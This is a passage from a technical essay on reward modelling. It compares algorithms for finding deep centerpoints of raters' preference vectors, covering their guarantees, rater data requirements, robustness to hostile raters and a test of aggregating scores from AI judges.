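Radon points lose quality because a halfspace that contains a Radon point may contain as few as two of the input points. A Tverberg point raises that minimum. If a set of points can be split into s groups whose convex hulls all share a point, the shared point is an s-Tverberg point. A Radon point is the case s = 2. For the numbers 1 to 5, the groups {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {3} make 3 a 3-Tverberg point.

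Any halfspace containing an s-Tverberg point contains at least one input from each group. If the algorithm draws t points at a time, the recursion becomes

(t choose s) × p^s.

This is below p if p is less than about (s/(et))^(s/(s−1)). The exponent is 2 when s = 2, which gives the familiar 1/d², and it approaches 1 as s grows.

Miller and Sheehy (2010), in *Approximate Centerpoints with Proofs*, used larger values of s to reach a quality of order 1/d^(s/(s−1)), but this requires computation of order (sd)^d. Tverberg's theorem guarantees a suitable split for any (s−1)(d+1)+1 points, but finding one is hard.

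Dutta and Pisula (2026), in *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension*, avoid the search by drawing more points than the theorem requires and splitting them at random:

1. Draw about s²d log s points and assign each one to a random group from 1 to s.
2. Use linear programming to look for non-negative weights that add up to one in each group and give every group the same weighted average.
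3. If such weights exist, that average is an s-Tverberg point. Add it to the population and delete a random point, as in the insert-and-delete process.

A random split nearly always works, which can be shown using a construction by Karanbir Sarkaria that turns each point and its group into a single vector in (s−1)(d+1) dimensions. The split fails only if some hyperplane through the origin has all t of these vectors strictly on one side. For a given hyperplane, each point's random assignment puts its vector on that side with probability at most 1 − 1/s, so all t vectors land there with probability at most e^(−t/s). With enough points, the sum of these probabilities over all the relevant hyperplanes is still small.

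The quality is roughly s/t, or 1/(sd log s). Choosing s close to log d gives a quality of order 1/(d log d log log d), only slightly below the ideal 1/d. A smaller s leaves the exponent too high, and a larger one requires too many points. Da Fonseca and Dutta cut the number of linear programs from about d³ to about d² by combining these Tverberg points with their layers.

The better growth rate can still come with a weaker guarantee for reward models of realistic size. With eight features, the layered version's formula gives a recommended s of 3, which means drawing 356 points at a time for a guaranteed depth of only about 1/270,000. Even the best choice of s guarantees only about 1/8,400, compared with 1/360 for layers of Radon points. With 768 features and the recommended s = 7, the guarantee is about 1/1.9 million. That beats the 1/2.4 million for Radon layers, but Har-Peled and Jones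 guarantee nearly 1/593,000. All these figures are lower bounds from proofs, and the actual points may be much deeper.

### Coming close to a deep point

In 2024 Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri reached depth of order 1/d in polynomial time by weakening the goal. Dutta and Pisula explain that the algorithm works for points after a little random noise is added to them. For the original points, its output need only come within a chosen distance ε of meeting the depth condition. Da Fonseca and Dutta describe the result as a point close to a deep one.

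A point close to a deep one can have depth zero. For example, if all the raters' vectors lie on a line, a point just off the line is in a halfspace that contains none of them.

For a reward model, though, a point close to a centerpoint may be enough. Suppose the output is within ε of a β-centerpoint z, and let v be the features of response a minus those of response b. Moving from z to the output changes a's lead over b by at most ε times the length of v. If more than a share 1 − β of the raters prefer a by more than this amount, then z does too, so the output still ranks a above b. The approximation can therefore reverse only narrow preferences, which errors in fitting the raters' vectors could also reverse.

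The obstacle is the running time, which Dutta and Pisula put at 2^80 × (d/ε)^16 steps, each a substantial computation. With eight features (d = 8) and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10^54 steps.

The table compares the main methods. The computation counts and running times leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and treat the failure probability and the small constants γ and ε in the Radon methods as fixed.

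| Method | Guaranteed quality | Main computations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming on samples, Clarkson and colleagues | 1/(d+1) − ε | Very large linear programs | (d/ε)^O(d) |
| Rounds, Clarkson and colleagues | 2/(3e(d+1)(d+2)) | d⁶ Radon points | d⁹ |
| Insert and delete, Har-Peled and Jones | (1−γ)/(d+2)² | d⁴ Radon points | d⁷ |
| Layers, da Fonseca and Dutta | (1−ε)/(4(d+1)(d+2)) | d³ Radon points | d⁶ |
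| Random splits, Dutta and Pisula | Order 1/(d log d log log d) | d³ linear programs | d^5.5, and longer for inputs with more digits |
| Layers of random splits, da Fonseca and Dutta | Order 1/(d log d log log d) | d² linear programs | Depends on the solver and the number of digits |
| Deterministic, Miller and Sheehy | 1/(2(d+1)²) | No random draws | n^O(log d) |

The Radon running times assume that each Radon point is found by Gaussian elimination, the usual way of solving linear equations, which takes about d³ steps. In theory, faster matrix multiplication would reduce the time for layers of Radon points from d⁶ to about d^5.37.

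### Sampling, failures and rounding

The algorithms can run in time that depends only on d because they can work on a random sample of raters. The sample has to be large enough that each halfspace contains about the same share of the sample as of the full pool. The required sample size depends on the number of features and the precision, but not on the size of the pool.

Clarkson and colleagues give an explicit bound. To keep the sample from overstating a halfspace's share by more than ε, except with probability δ, they draw

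(3/ε²) × (d log(30/ε) + log(1/δ))

raters. With eight features, the precision used in their analysis is ε = 1/360, so a 1% failure probability takes about 31 million draws. Har-Peled and Jones need only about d³ log d draws, because they measure the error relative to the size of each share. If the pool is smaller than the required sample, developers can simply use every rater.

Lowering the failure probability takes few extra levels or layers. In the tree, each extra level squares the ratio of a halfspace's failure probability to the threshold T. In the layered version, the number of extra layers grows only with the logarithm of 1/φ, where φ is the permitted failure probability.

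Developers can also run an algorithm several times and take an approximate centerpoint of the outputs. If the share of failed runs is smaller than this point's depth among the outputs, the point lies in the convex hull of the successful outputs. It is then also a β-centerpoint, because the set of β-centerpoints is convex. Clarkson and colleagues use this method to combine the results of several linear programs.

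Even successful runs can produce different vectors, which can rank two responses differently unless a large enough supermajority of raters prefers the same response. Saving the random seed lets others reproduce a run's vector, but it doesn't make that vector more representative than another run's.

Exact arithmetic is also a problem because the coordinates can get longer at each layer. A Radon point may need about d times as many bits per coordinate as the points it is computed from. With eight features and 17 layers, the number of bits could grow by a factor of around 10^15.

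Ordinary floating-point arithmetic limits the length of the numbers but introduces small errors, so the output may only be close to a deep point. da Fonseca and Dutta showed that rounding each new point to a fine enough grid still gives an exact guarantee, with quality reduced by a further factor of 1−ε. Their proof assumes whole-number coordinates, a pool at least as large as the required sample, and ε of at most 1/3. It widens each shallow halfspace slightly to allow for rounding errors. With whole-number coordinates, a vector can't be extremely close to a hyperplane through d others without lying on it, so if the grid is fine enough, the wider halfspace gains at most the d vectors that were on the original boundary.

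The grid has to be very fine. With eight features, 16-bit coordinates and 17 layers, the formula requires 137 binary places, far more than double-precision numbers provide. A developer who cares only about preferences with clear leads could probably use much less precision, for the same reason that a point close to a deep one may be good enough.

### Can anyone check the answer?

One halfspace that contains a point and too few raters is enough to prove that the point is too shallow, but proving that it is deep enough means ruling out every such halfspace. *Regression Depth and Center Points* credits Shang-Hua Teng with a proof that testing whether a point is a centerpoint is coNP-complete when the number of features can vary.

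Nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of raters, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *From Ham-Sandwich to Centerpoints* (2026) adds that computing a point's Tukey depth, or finding a deepest point, is also hard when the number of features can vary.

Exact checks of a point's depth are still possible for small problems. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) treats the check as a search for the direction in which the fewest raters' vectors lie at or beyond the point. The search rules out many directions at once, but it can take exponential time. A faster test is to try many random directions, or the feature differences between real pairs of responses. Each direction gives an upper limit on the point's depth, so the test can show that a point is shallow but can't prove that it is deep.

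Miller and Sheehy avoid this problem by building a proof of depth along with the point. The proof is a list of separate groups of raters, each with weights that make the weighted average of its members' vectors equal the point. Any halfspace containing the point must contain at least one rater from each group, so if there are r groups among n raters, the depth is at least r/n. Anyone with the raters' vectors can check the weights with simple arithmetic.

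The algorithm builds these groups through repeated Radon steps. Suppose each of d+2 points already has r groups of raters that average to it, and no rater belongs to more than one group. The Radon point is a weighted average of the points on each side of the split, so merging one group from each point on a side gives a larger group that averages to the Radon point. Each side yields r merged groups, so the Radon point has 2r. The algorithm then trims each merged group to at most d+1 raters, which is always enough to keep the Radon point in the group's hull.

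With eight features and 1,620 raters, the final proof consists of ten groups of at most nine raters. Whenever the chosen vector ranks one response above another, at least one rater in each group agrees.

This method makes no random choices, so the same input always produces the same vector. Its running time, n^O(log d), grows faster than any fixed power of n and d. *Approximating Tverberg Points in Linear Time for Any Fixed Dimension* (2011) reduces the time to d^O(log d) × n and also produces a checkable proof, but lowers the guaranteed quality to order 1/d³.

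## How many raters, features and comparisons does it need?

A guaranteed depth is a share of the raters, so its practical value depends on how many raters there are. PRISM, a dataset of judgments of chatbot responses, has 1,500 raters from 75 countries. With eight features, every closed halfspace containing an exact centerpoint would also contain the preference vectors of at least 167 of those raters. The best guarantee for Radon points, just under 1/100, lowers that minimum to 15, and the layered algorithm's guarantee of 1/360 lowers it to 5.

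| Features | Exact centerpoint | Insert and delete | Layers of Radon points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 167 | 15 | 5 |
| 64 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the minimum is k raters, the point must rank a above b whenever fewer than k raters fail to prefer a. With eight features, an exact centerpoint therefore tolerates up to 166 dissenters out of 1,500, while the layered algorithm tolerates up to four. Where the table shows a 1, the guarantee covers only unanimous preferences. The bottom row is realistic because several of the reward models discussed below use feature vectors of length 4,096.

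### When any rater's own vector will do

In a pool of n raters, each rater's own vector has depth at least 1/n, so an algorithm that guarantees a quality of 1/n or less could meet its guarantee by picking one rater and ignoring everyone else. The layered algorithm of da Fonseca and Dutta does this with small pools. The largest pool it treats this way grows from 360 raters with eight features to 17,160 with 64 and about 67 million with 4,096.

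With 1,500 raters, the layered guarantee becomes trivial at 18 features and the insert-and-delete guarantee at 37. Developers could still compute Radon points, and the result would stay in the convex hull of the raters' vectors, so its depth would be at least 1/n. But with 4,096 features, computing each Radon point requires 4,098 input vectors, and there are only 1,500.

A better algorithm wouldn't help in that case. With so many features, 1,500 vectors normally form a simplex, the worst case for depth. Every weighted average of the raters' vectors, including the mean and each rater's own vector, then has a depth of exactly 1/1,500. Har-Peled and Robson call the centerpoint theorem's bound "all but meaningless" when there are nearly as many features as points.

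### Guaranteed depth and actual depth

With fewer features, the chosen point may be much deeper than its guarantee. Developers can estimate its depth by sampling directions and taking the smallest share of raters found on either side of the point, but this gives an upper bound that can be far too high. Suppose 1,500 raters' vectors are all the same distance from one another, which is possible with 1,500 features. The mean has a depth of 1/1,500, or about 0.07%, because some directions isolate a single rater, but these are too rare to find by chance. A random direction splits the raters almost evenly, so after 10,000 random directions the smallest share would still be about 47%.

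Feature differences between real responses make better test directions, because they correspond to comparisons the reward model will have to make. A shallow direction does little harm if no pair of responses produces it. But a test on existing responses can miss shallow directions that matter later, because training pushes the language model towards new, high-scoring responses.

### Giving each rater a shorter vector

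One remedy is a low-rank reward model, which keeps the long feature vector but lets raters differ in only K ways. It learns K reward functions that all raters share, called a basis, and gives each rater K weights. If the columns of a matrix V hold the basis, rater i's full preference vector is θ_i = V w_i, where w_i is the short vector of weights. Developers can find a centerpoint of the short vectors and multiply it by V, so the guaranteed depth depends on K instead of 4,096.

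Park and colleagues analyzed this approach in theory, assuming that K is much smaller than the original number of features and that the raters' short vectors span all K dimensions. If the vectors didn't span them all, the data would contain too little information about some dimensions.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* tested its reward-feature model on synthetic raters, who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. It predicted about 70% of a new rater's choices when it had 32 features and ten comparisons from that rater. With 32 features and 1,500 raters, an exact centerpoint would guarantee at least 46 raters in every halfspace containing the chosen point, while the insert-and-delete method would guarantee only two.

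Features can also come from a human-readable list. *FaST* (2025) scores responses on a set of discovered features and learns a user's weight on each one from a questionnaire. The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest gains on real people, using a low-rank basis fitted to 4,096-dimensional features. On PRISM, with about four comparisons per person, its accuracy for new users was 71%, against 61% for a single shared reward model. For people comparing summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new person, its accuracy was 66.7%, against the shared model's 64.3%.

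When Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, they found that the released code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore tell the two apart by the brackets. After they corrected this, accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. The original authors told them privately that the bug had affected the published accuracies.

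Eldagla and colleagues then built a model that splits each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. They fitted it to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each and between 1 and 20 basis functions. The model beat the pretrained one by three percentage points, but deleting every personal part changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing from personal weights. A test on 60 new people gave a similar result:

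| Comparisons from the new person | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. On synthetic raters with planted tastes, a rater's own vector predicted their choices 40 points better than another rater's vector did. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in PRISM's real responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 comparisons per person. The null result could still occur because the real preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment are weaker than the planted ones, or because this feature vector doesn't express them linearly.

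This is a problem for any aggregator that works on raters' vectors. If the personal parts are close to zero, the vectors nearly coincide, and so do the mean and the centerpoint. If the personal parts are large but mostly noise, the centerpoint lies deep within a set of vectors that differ mainly because of fitting errors. Before choosing an aggregator, developers should check whether each rater's vector predicts that rater's unseen choices better than another rater's vector does.

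### What disagreement does a low-rank model discard?

A low-rank model gives two responses the same score for every rater if their feature difference is perpendicular to all the basis vectors. Suppose 1,485 raters differ only in how they weigh detail and warmth, while another 15 also care strongly about whether recipes comply with a religious diet. With two basis functions, the fit will probably favour detail and warmth, because those features explain most of the choices, and the 15 raters' concern is then lost before anyone computes a centerpoint. The centerpoint guarantee applies to the fitted vectors, which may all give equal scores to two responses even when some raters strongly prefer one of them.

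A method can also lose information about how raters disagree if it learns the features from pooled choices. In experiments with synthetic raters, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* included a model that learned its features without data on who made each choice, then fitted weights for each new rater. It did no better than a model with no personal weights. Recording who made each choice therefore matters for learning the features as well as for fitting the weights.

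Limits on the weights can also remove disagreement. Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so with a single basis function everyone gets the same vector. On synthetic raters with opposed tastes, Eldagla and colleagues measured 51% accuracy for this model, about the same as guessing, and 89% for one that allows negative weights. With two basis functions, the restricted model also reached 89%, because it could use one for each taste.

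If the weights are unrestricted, many bases describe the same raters. Developers can mix the columns of V with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any rater's scores. Centerpoints are affine equivariant, so the choice of basis doesn't affect the rewards they produce, though it can affect the rewards from the geometric median.

Ideal-point models describe disagreement differently. Each rater has an ideal point z_i in feature space, and the closer a response is to it, the better. The halfspace argument still works if distances are ordinary straight-line distances. Rater i prefers a to b when

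2⟨z_i, φ(a) − φ(b)⟩ > |φ(a)|² − |φ(b)|²,

so the ideal points of everyone who prefers a fill one side of a hyperplane, which may not pass through the origin. A β-centerpoint of the ideal points therefore respects any preference held by more than a share 1 − β of the raters. Unlike preference vectors, ideal points also have a natural scale, because they are positions among the responses. PAL, a published model of this kind that Bose and colleagues tested, first passes the points through a neural network, so the centerpoint would have to be found after that step.

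### How precisely must developers know each vector?

The guarantee so far assumes that the fitted vectors are correct. Suppose instead that each is within distance r of the rater's true vector, and let v = φ(a) − φ(b). The error can change a rater's lead for a over b by at most r times the length of v.

Let z be a β-centerpoint of the fitted vectors. If z scores a above b by more than r|v|, then at least a share β of the fitted vectors do too, so at least a share β of the raters truly prefer a. If z's margin is smaller, the guarantee fails, because every rater could truly prefer b and small errors could have reversed the preference in every fitted vector.

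For example, three raters with vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2) have the mean (2/3, 2), which is also an exact centerpoint. If response a's features minus response b's are (2, −1), this vector scores b above a by about 0.67. The required margin is the error multiplied by the length of the feature difference, 2.24. The guarantee therefore holds for errors of 0.2, which require a margin of 0.45, but not for errors of 0.4, which require 0.89.

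A rough calculation shows how many comparisons this precision takes. Suppose developers scale the features so that differences between responses are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. In a large sample of m comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit estimates each weight with a variance of at least about 4/m. The typical length of the error is then about

r ≈ 2√(d/m).

With eight features, reaching r = 0.2 takes about 800 comparisons per rater, or 1.2 million for 1,500 raters. With 50 comparisons per rater, r is about 0.8. A typical feature difference has a length of about 2.8, so the centerpoint would have to score one response about 2.3 points above the other. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of that size corresponds to a 91% chance of choosing the higher-scoring response.

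This margin is cautious because it allows for every rater's error to point in the worst direction for the same comparison. The distance between vectors can also exaggerate the practical error. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two halves and fitted a shared vector to each. The vectors' cosine was only 0.37, so if both had length one, they would be about 1.1 apart. But their scores on unseen comparisons had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies differed by only 0.2 percentage points, because the vectors differed mostly in directions in which real responses rarely differ. Developers could therefore measure errors in raters' leads on real pairs of responses instead of errors in the raw vectors.

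A penalty on the personal weights reduces the noise by pulling each rater's vector towards the shared one. It also makes the raters look more alike than they are, so any depth measured later will understate their disagreement.

### More raters or more comparisons from each?

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between hiring more raters and collecting more comparisons from each. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives a bound on the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its average loss over the whole population. For n raters with m comparisons each, and a large n, the bound is roughly proportional to

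√((W/m + B)/n),

where W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. More raters reduce both.

Suppose W and B are equal and the budget is 15,000 comparisons. Collecting 100 from each of 150 raters makes the bound about three times as large as collecting 10 from each of 1,500 raters. The bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater.

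One comparison per rater is too few for a centerpoint, because it shows only which side of a hyperplane the rater's vector is on, and estimating a vector with eight weights takes many more. Sharing features across raters lowers the number of weights to estimate, but each rater still has to answer repeatedly. A centerpoint pipeline therefore needs many answers from each of a smaller group of people, while pooled training can use thousands of people who each answer once.

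### Some labels aren't stable preferences

Extra comparisons help only if the rater has a steady preference to estimate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many raters lack one. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Most of their evidence on harm comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

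Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's scores. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

The sampling procedure makes the 18.6% figure harder to interpret. The researchers repeatedly sampled five raters and took the majority label, with 50 as the cutoff for harm. Compared with the full pool, 17 prompts changed label when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 did when they used only the less consistent half. Some labels may therefore have flipped because the small panels had different members, regardless of how reliable those members were. The consistency measure can also penalize careful raters, because someone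 who finds one privacy request harmless and another dangerous will have widely varying scores within that theme. Labels depend heavily on which raters developers keep, but this doesn't establish that the excluded raters were wrong. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

A rater who answers at random gets a short vector, and if nearly all the vectors are close to the origin, the centerpoint will be too. Rankings based on it would then depend on small, mostly accidental differences. A rater who consistently reacts to wording may instead get a long, precise vector that measures the wrong thing, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct it.

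Checking for instability takes a lot of each rater's time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is more than the ten comparisons that the reward-feature model used to fit a new rater's entire vector. Demographic data is a poor substitute for either the repeated items or the comparisons. In *PluriHarms*, raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, partly because most of the variation was between prompts. Traits also did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent.

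### A ball that works in any dimension

If developers can't reduce the number of features, they can replace the central point with a central ball. Har-Peled and Robson randomly divide the raters into many groups that are still large enough for most of their means to be close to the overall mean. They then merge each group whose mean is too far away with one whose mean is close. The convex hull of every resulting group meets a ball around the overall mean, so any halfspace that contains the ball contains at least one rater from each group.

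The ball's radius is δ times the largest distance between any two raters' vectors, and each group has at most 2/δ² + 6 raters. For δ = 0.1, each group has at most 206 raters, so every halfspace containing the ball contains at least 1/206 of the pool, or about 0.5%. This holds whether the vectors have eight features or 4,096. The proof requires at least 20,705 raters for this δ, and the paper's simpler sufficient condition requires 67,500. A pool of 1,500 is large enough for δ = 0.2, and every halfspace containing the ball then contains at least 27 raters.

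For rankings, the ball works much like estimation error. If the mean vector scores a above b by more than the ball's radius times the length of φ(a) − φ(b), at least the guaranteed share of raters prefer a, but closer comparisons have no guarantee. If every vector has length at most one, the radius for δ = 0.1 can be as large as 0.2. If the mean vector is shorter than the radius, no comparison can reach the required margin, so the guarantee may not cover any comparisons when raters' preferences nearly cancel out.

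Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a stronger guarantee. Let s be the root-mean-square distance of the raters' vectors from their mean. If the mean vector scores a above b by more than t × s × |φ(a) − φ(b)|, then more than a fraction t²/(1 + t²) of the raters prefer a. The ball with δ = 0.1 corresponds to t of about 0.14, so the guarantee covers about 2% of the raters instead of 0.5%, and it requires no minimum pool size. The groups are still useful as a proof of depth that others can check.

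Both guarantees apply to the mean, which is sensitive to extreme vectors. One very long vector also increases the spread, which raises the margin that a comparison needs.

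## How well does it resist careless, hostile or strategic raters?

A single rater who can report any vector can move the mean anywhere. Centerpoints are much harder to move, because they depend mainly on how many vectors lie in each direction and much less on their lengths.

Suppose a share ε of the vectors, called the contamination, comes from careless, faulty or hostile raters. Any closed halfspace containing a β-centerpoint holds at least a share β of all the vectors. Bad vectors account for at most ε of that, so honest raters' vectors in the halfspace make up at least a share β − ε of the pool. If ε is below β, every such halfspace contains at least one honest rater's vector. The centerpoint then lies in the convex hull of the honest raters' vectors, even if developers don't know which vectors those are, so any preference that all honest raters share also holds at the centerpoint.

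With eight features and 1,500 raters, the limits are:

| Method | Guaranteed quality | Contamination must be below | Bad raters tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact centerpoint | 1/9 | 11% | 166 |
| Insert and delete | Just under 1/100 | 1% | 14 |
| Layers of Radon points | 1/360 | 0.3% | 4 |

With fewer bad raters, the centerpoint's ranking can be guaranteed even when some honest raters disagree. If 100 of the 1,500 raters are hostile, every closed halfspace containing an exact centerpoint holds at least 167 preference vectors, of which at least 67 are from honest raters. The centerpoint must therefore rank a above b if at most 66 of the 1,400 honest raters fail to prefer a, whatever the hostile raters report.

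The limits for the fast algorithms are low enough to matter in practice. They apply to accounts rather than people, so one person with five accounts could exceed the limit for the layered algorithm. The chosen point may be much deeper than the algorithm guarantees, and so tolerate more bad accounts, but developers can't easily confirm its depth.

No rule can guarantee resistance to a larger share of hostile raters than an exact centerpoint does. Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint*, illustrate this with three points at the corners of a triangle, one of them hostile. The convex hull of the two honest points is one side of the triangle, but nobody knows which side, and no point lies on all three. The same argument works for d+1 equal clusters in d dimensions, so once 1/(d+1) of the raters are hostile, no method can guarantee a result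 inside the honest raters' convex hull.

Even a few hostile raters can decide contested comparisons. If 50 honest raters give a single feature a weight of −1 and another 50 give it a weight of 1, one hostile rater can choose which weight becomes the median.

### Small movements can still reverse preferences

Statisticians often measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. The mean of n vectors has a breakdown point of 1/n. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) proved in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* that the breakdown point is at least about one half for any point that minimizes the sum of distances to the data. This covers the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each weight separately, but not the mean,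 which minimizes the sum of squared distances.

If hostile raters replace 10% of the vectors, the geometric median moves by at most 4.5 times the average distance of the remaining vectors from their own median. If they replace 40%, the limit is 12 times that distance.

By this measure, the geometric median is far more robust than an exact centerpoint, which can break down at 1/(d+1). But a combined vector can stay close to the honest raters and still reverse a preference they all share. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and two honest raters have the vector (−6, 1) while two have (6, 1). They disagree about detail, but all like warmth. A fifth, hostile rater reports (0, −100).

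| Aggregator | Combined vector | Prefers more warmth? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, −19.2) | No |
| Geometric median | (0, −0.55) | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Exact centerpoint | Any point from (−6, 1) to (6, 1) | Yes |

The hostile rater pulls the geometric median downwards with the same force however long the reported vector is. The honest raters pull mostly sideways, in opposite directions, so the median has to drop below zero before their upward pull balances the hostile one. An exact centerpoint must lie on the line between the honest raters, because any point below that line is in a halfspace that contains only the hostile rater.

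The geometric median's failure here also depends on units. Doubling the values of the detail feature shrinks the honest raters' weights on detail to −3 and 3 and raises the geometric median's weight on warmth to 0.23. The coordinate-wise median does well in this example, but in the earlier one it reversed a preference that three honest raters shared.

Capping the length of the vectors, as suggested earlier for the mean, is a simpler defence. No result can then move arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is no longer informative. If every vector has length at most one, replacing 10% of them moves the mean by at most 0.2. The mean's preference between two options stays the same if the original difference in their scores is more than 0.2 times the length of the difference between their feature vectors. This protects only clear preferences, but it works with any number of features.

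### The Tukey median when there is one true centre

The Tukey median, the deepest point, is harder to move if the honest vectors are symmetric around a centre. Any halfspace containing that centre holds at least half of the honest vectors. Suppose hostile raters then join and make up a share ε of the enlarged pool.

1. The centre still has depth at least (1 − ε)/2.
2. The Tukey median is at least as deep as the centre.
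3. Hostile raters contribute at most ε to its depth, so honest raters contribute at least (1 − ε)/2 − ε, or (1 − 3ε)/2.

The honest part is positive if ε is below one third. If hostile raters replace honest ones instead of joining them, the centre's depth can fall to 1/2 − ε, and ε must then be below one quarter.

Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, show that neither limit can be improved for three or more features. Their example for replacement puts four equal groups at the corners of a square in three-dimensional space. Moving one corner far out of the plane creates a tetrahedron in which every point has depth one quarter, so every point is a Tukey median, including some arbitrarily far from the original square. Without symmetry, the breakdown point falls to 1/(d+1). For symmetric data, they also describe a method with a breakdown point of one half, which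 finds the symmetric distribution that best matches the share of vectors in each halfspace.

The Tukey median also has the best possible error rate in a standard statistical model. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, assume that honest vectors follow a Gaussian distribution around a true centre, with the same spread in every direction. With n vectors and moderate contamination, the Tukey median's squared distance from the centre is at most of order

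max(d/n, ε²).

No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For the coordinate-wise median, the worst-case order is d × max(1/n, ε²), so contamination can move it about √d times as far, or 2.8 times with eight features and 64 times with 4,096. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) notes that the geometric median also falls short of the best rate.

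The number of features may matter less if raters differ in only a few ways. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) relates the error to the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction. Such a result would suit a low-rank reward model. But the paper leaves open whether it holds when the effective rank and the number of features grow with the sample size, so it offers little assurance for 1,500 raters and 4,096 features.

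These error rates don't apply to approximate centerpoints. Suppose 0.5% of a very large pool is hostile, there are eight features, and the honest vectors follow the Gaussian model. A halfspace that starts at the chosen point and faces away from the centre must contain enough honest raters, which limits how far out the point can be. The limit is about 0.01 standard deviations for the Tukey median, 1.2 for a point of depth 1/9, and 2.6 for a point of depth 1/100. A typical honest rater's vector is about 2.8 standard deviations from the centre, so a depth guarantee of 1/100 is only slightly better than picking one honest rater at random. Radon points may be much closer to the centre, but their depth guarantee doesn't establish that.

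The table compares the main options. Its error column uses the Gaussian model and leaves out constants and sampling error.

| Aggregator | Breakdown point | Error from contamination | Changes of coordinates it follows | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n | Unlimited | All affine maps | Very fast |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | ε√d | Shifts and separate rescaling of each feature | Very fast |
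| Geometric median | 1/2 | Up to ε√d | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling | Fast |
| Tukey median | 1/(d+1), or 1/4 to 1/3 for symmetric data | ε | All affine maps | NP-hard when d can vary |
| Iterated Radon points | At least the guaranteed quality, about 1/d² | Limited, but the guarantee doesn't shrink to zero with ε | All affine maps | Polynomial in d |

All these error rates assume, as pooled training does, that honest raters' vectors are noisy measurements of one true vector. If raters have different values, there may be no true vector to estimate, and a small group of honest raters can look just like contamination.

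### A test with faulty AI judges

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) tested robust aggregation on AI judges that score responses on several attributes. They used 13 open-weight models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters and grouped some of them into juries of three. They combined each jury's scores with the mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

The reference scores came from the three benchmarks: human ratings on five attributes in HelpSteer 2, GPT-4 ratings on four in UltraFeedback, and a single preference score in HelpSteer 3. The researchers replaced up to 50% of the judges' scores with artificial ones and calculated the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the reference scores.

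| Replacement scores | Result |
|---|---|
| All zeros, or the reference scores inverted | The mean and geometric median differed by at most 0.3 points |
| Each attribute set at random to its lowest or highest score | With 30% replaced on HelpSteer 2, one jury's error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean |
| Extreme values far off the scale | With 40% replaced on HelpSteer 2, the error was about 9.2 with the geometric median and 4,951 with the mean |
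| Reference scores plus moderate, unbiased noise | The mean did slightly best |

The largest gap is the least informative because HelpSteer 2 uses a scale from 0 to 4. Developers could reject impossible scores or clip them to the scale, which would keep the mean from being off by thousands of points. Random extremes are a fairer test because each score is valid on its own. They also show a difference between the two medians, which did about equally well on the other kinds of corruption.

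Real failures, in which the software couldn't read a judge's answer and recorded zeros, were much rarer than the artificial ones. They occurred in 0.59% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest model failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 examples. Without artificial corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher.

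The unbiased noise was a control. All three methods improved as more of it replaced the judges' scores, presumably because the noisy scores were closer to the reference than the judges' own. The mean did best because unbiased errors tend to cancel.

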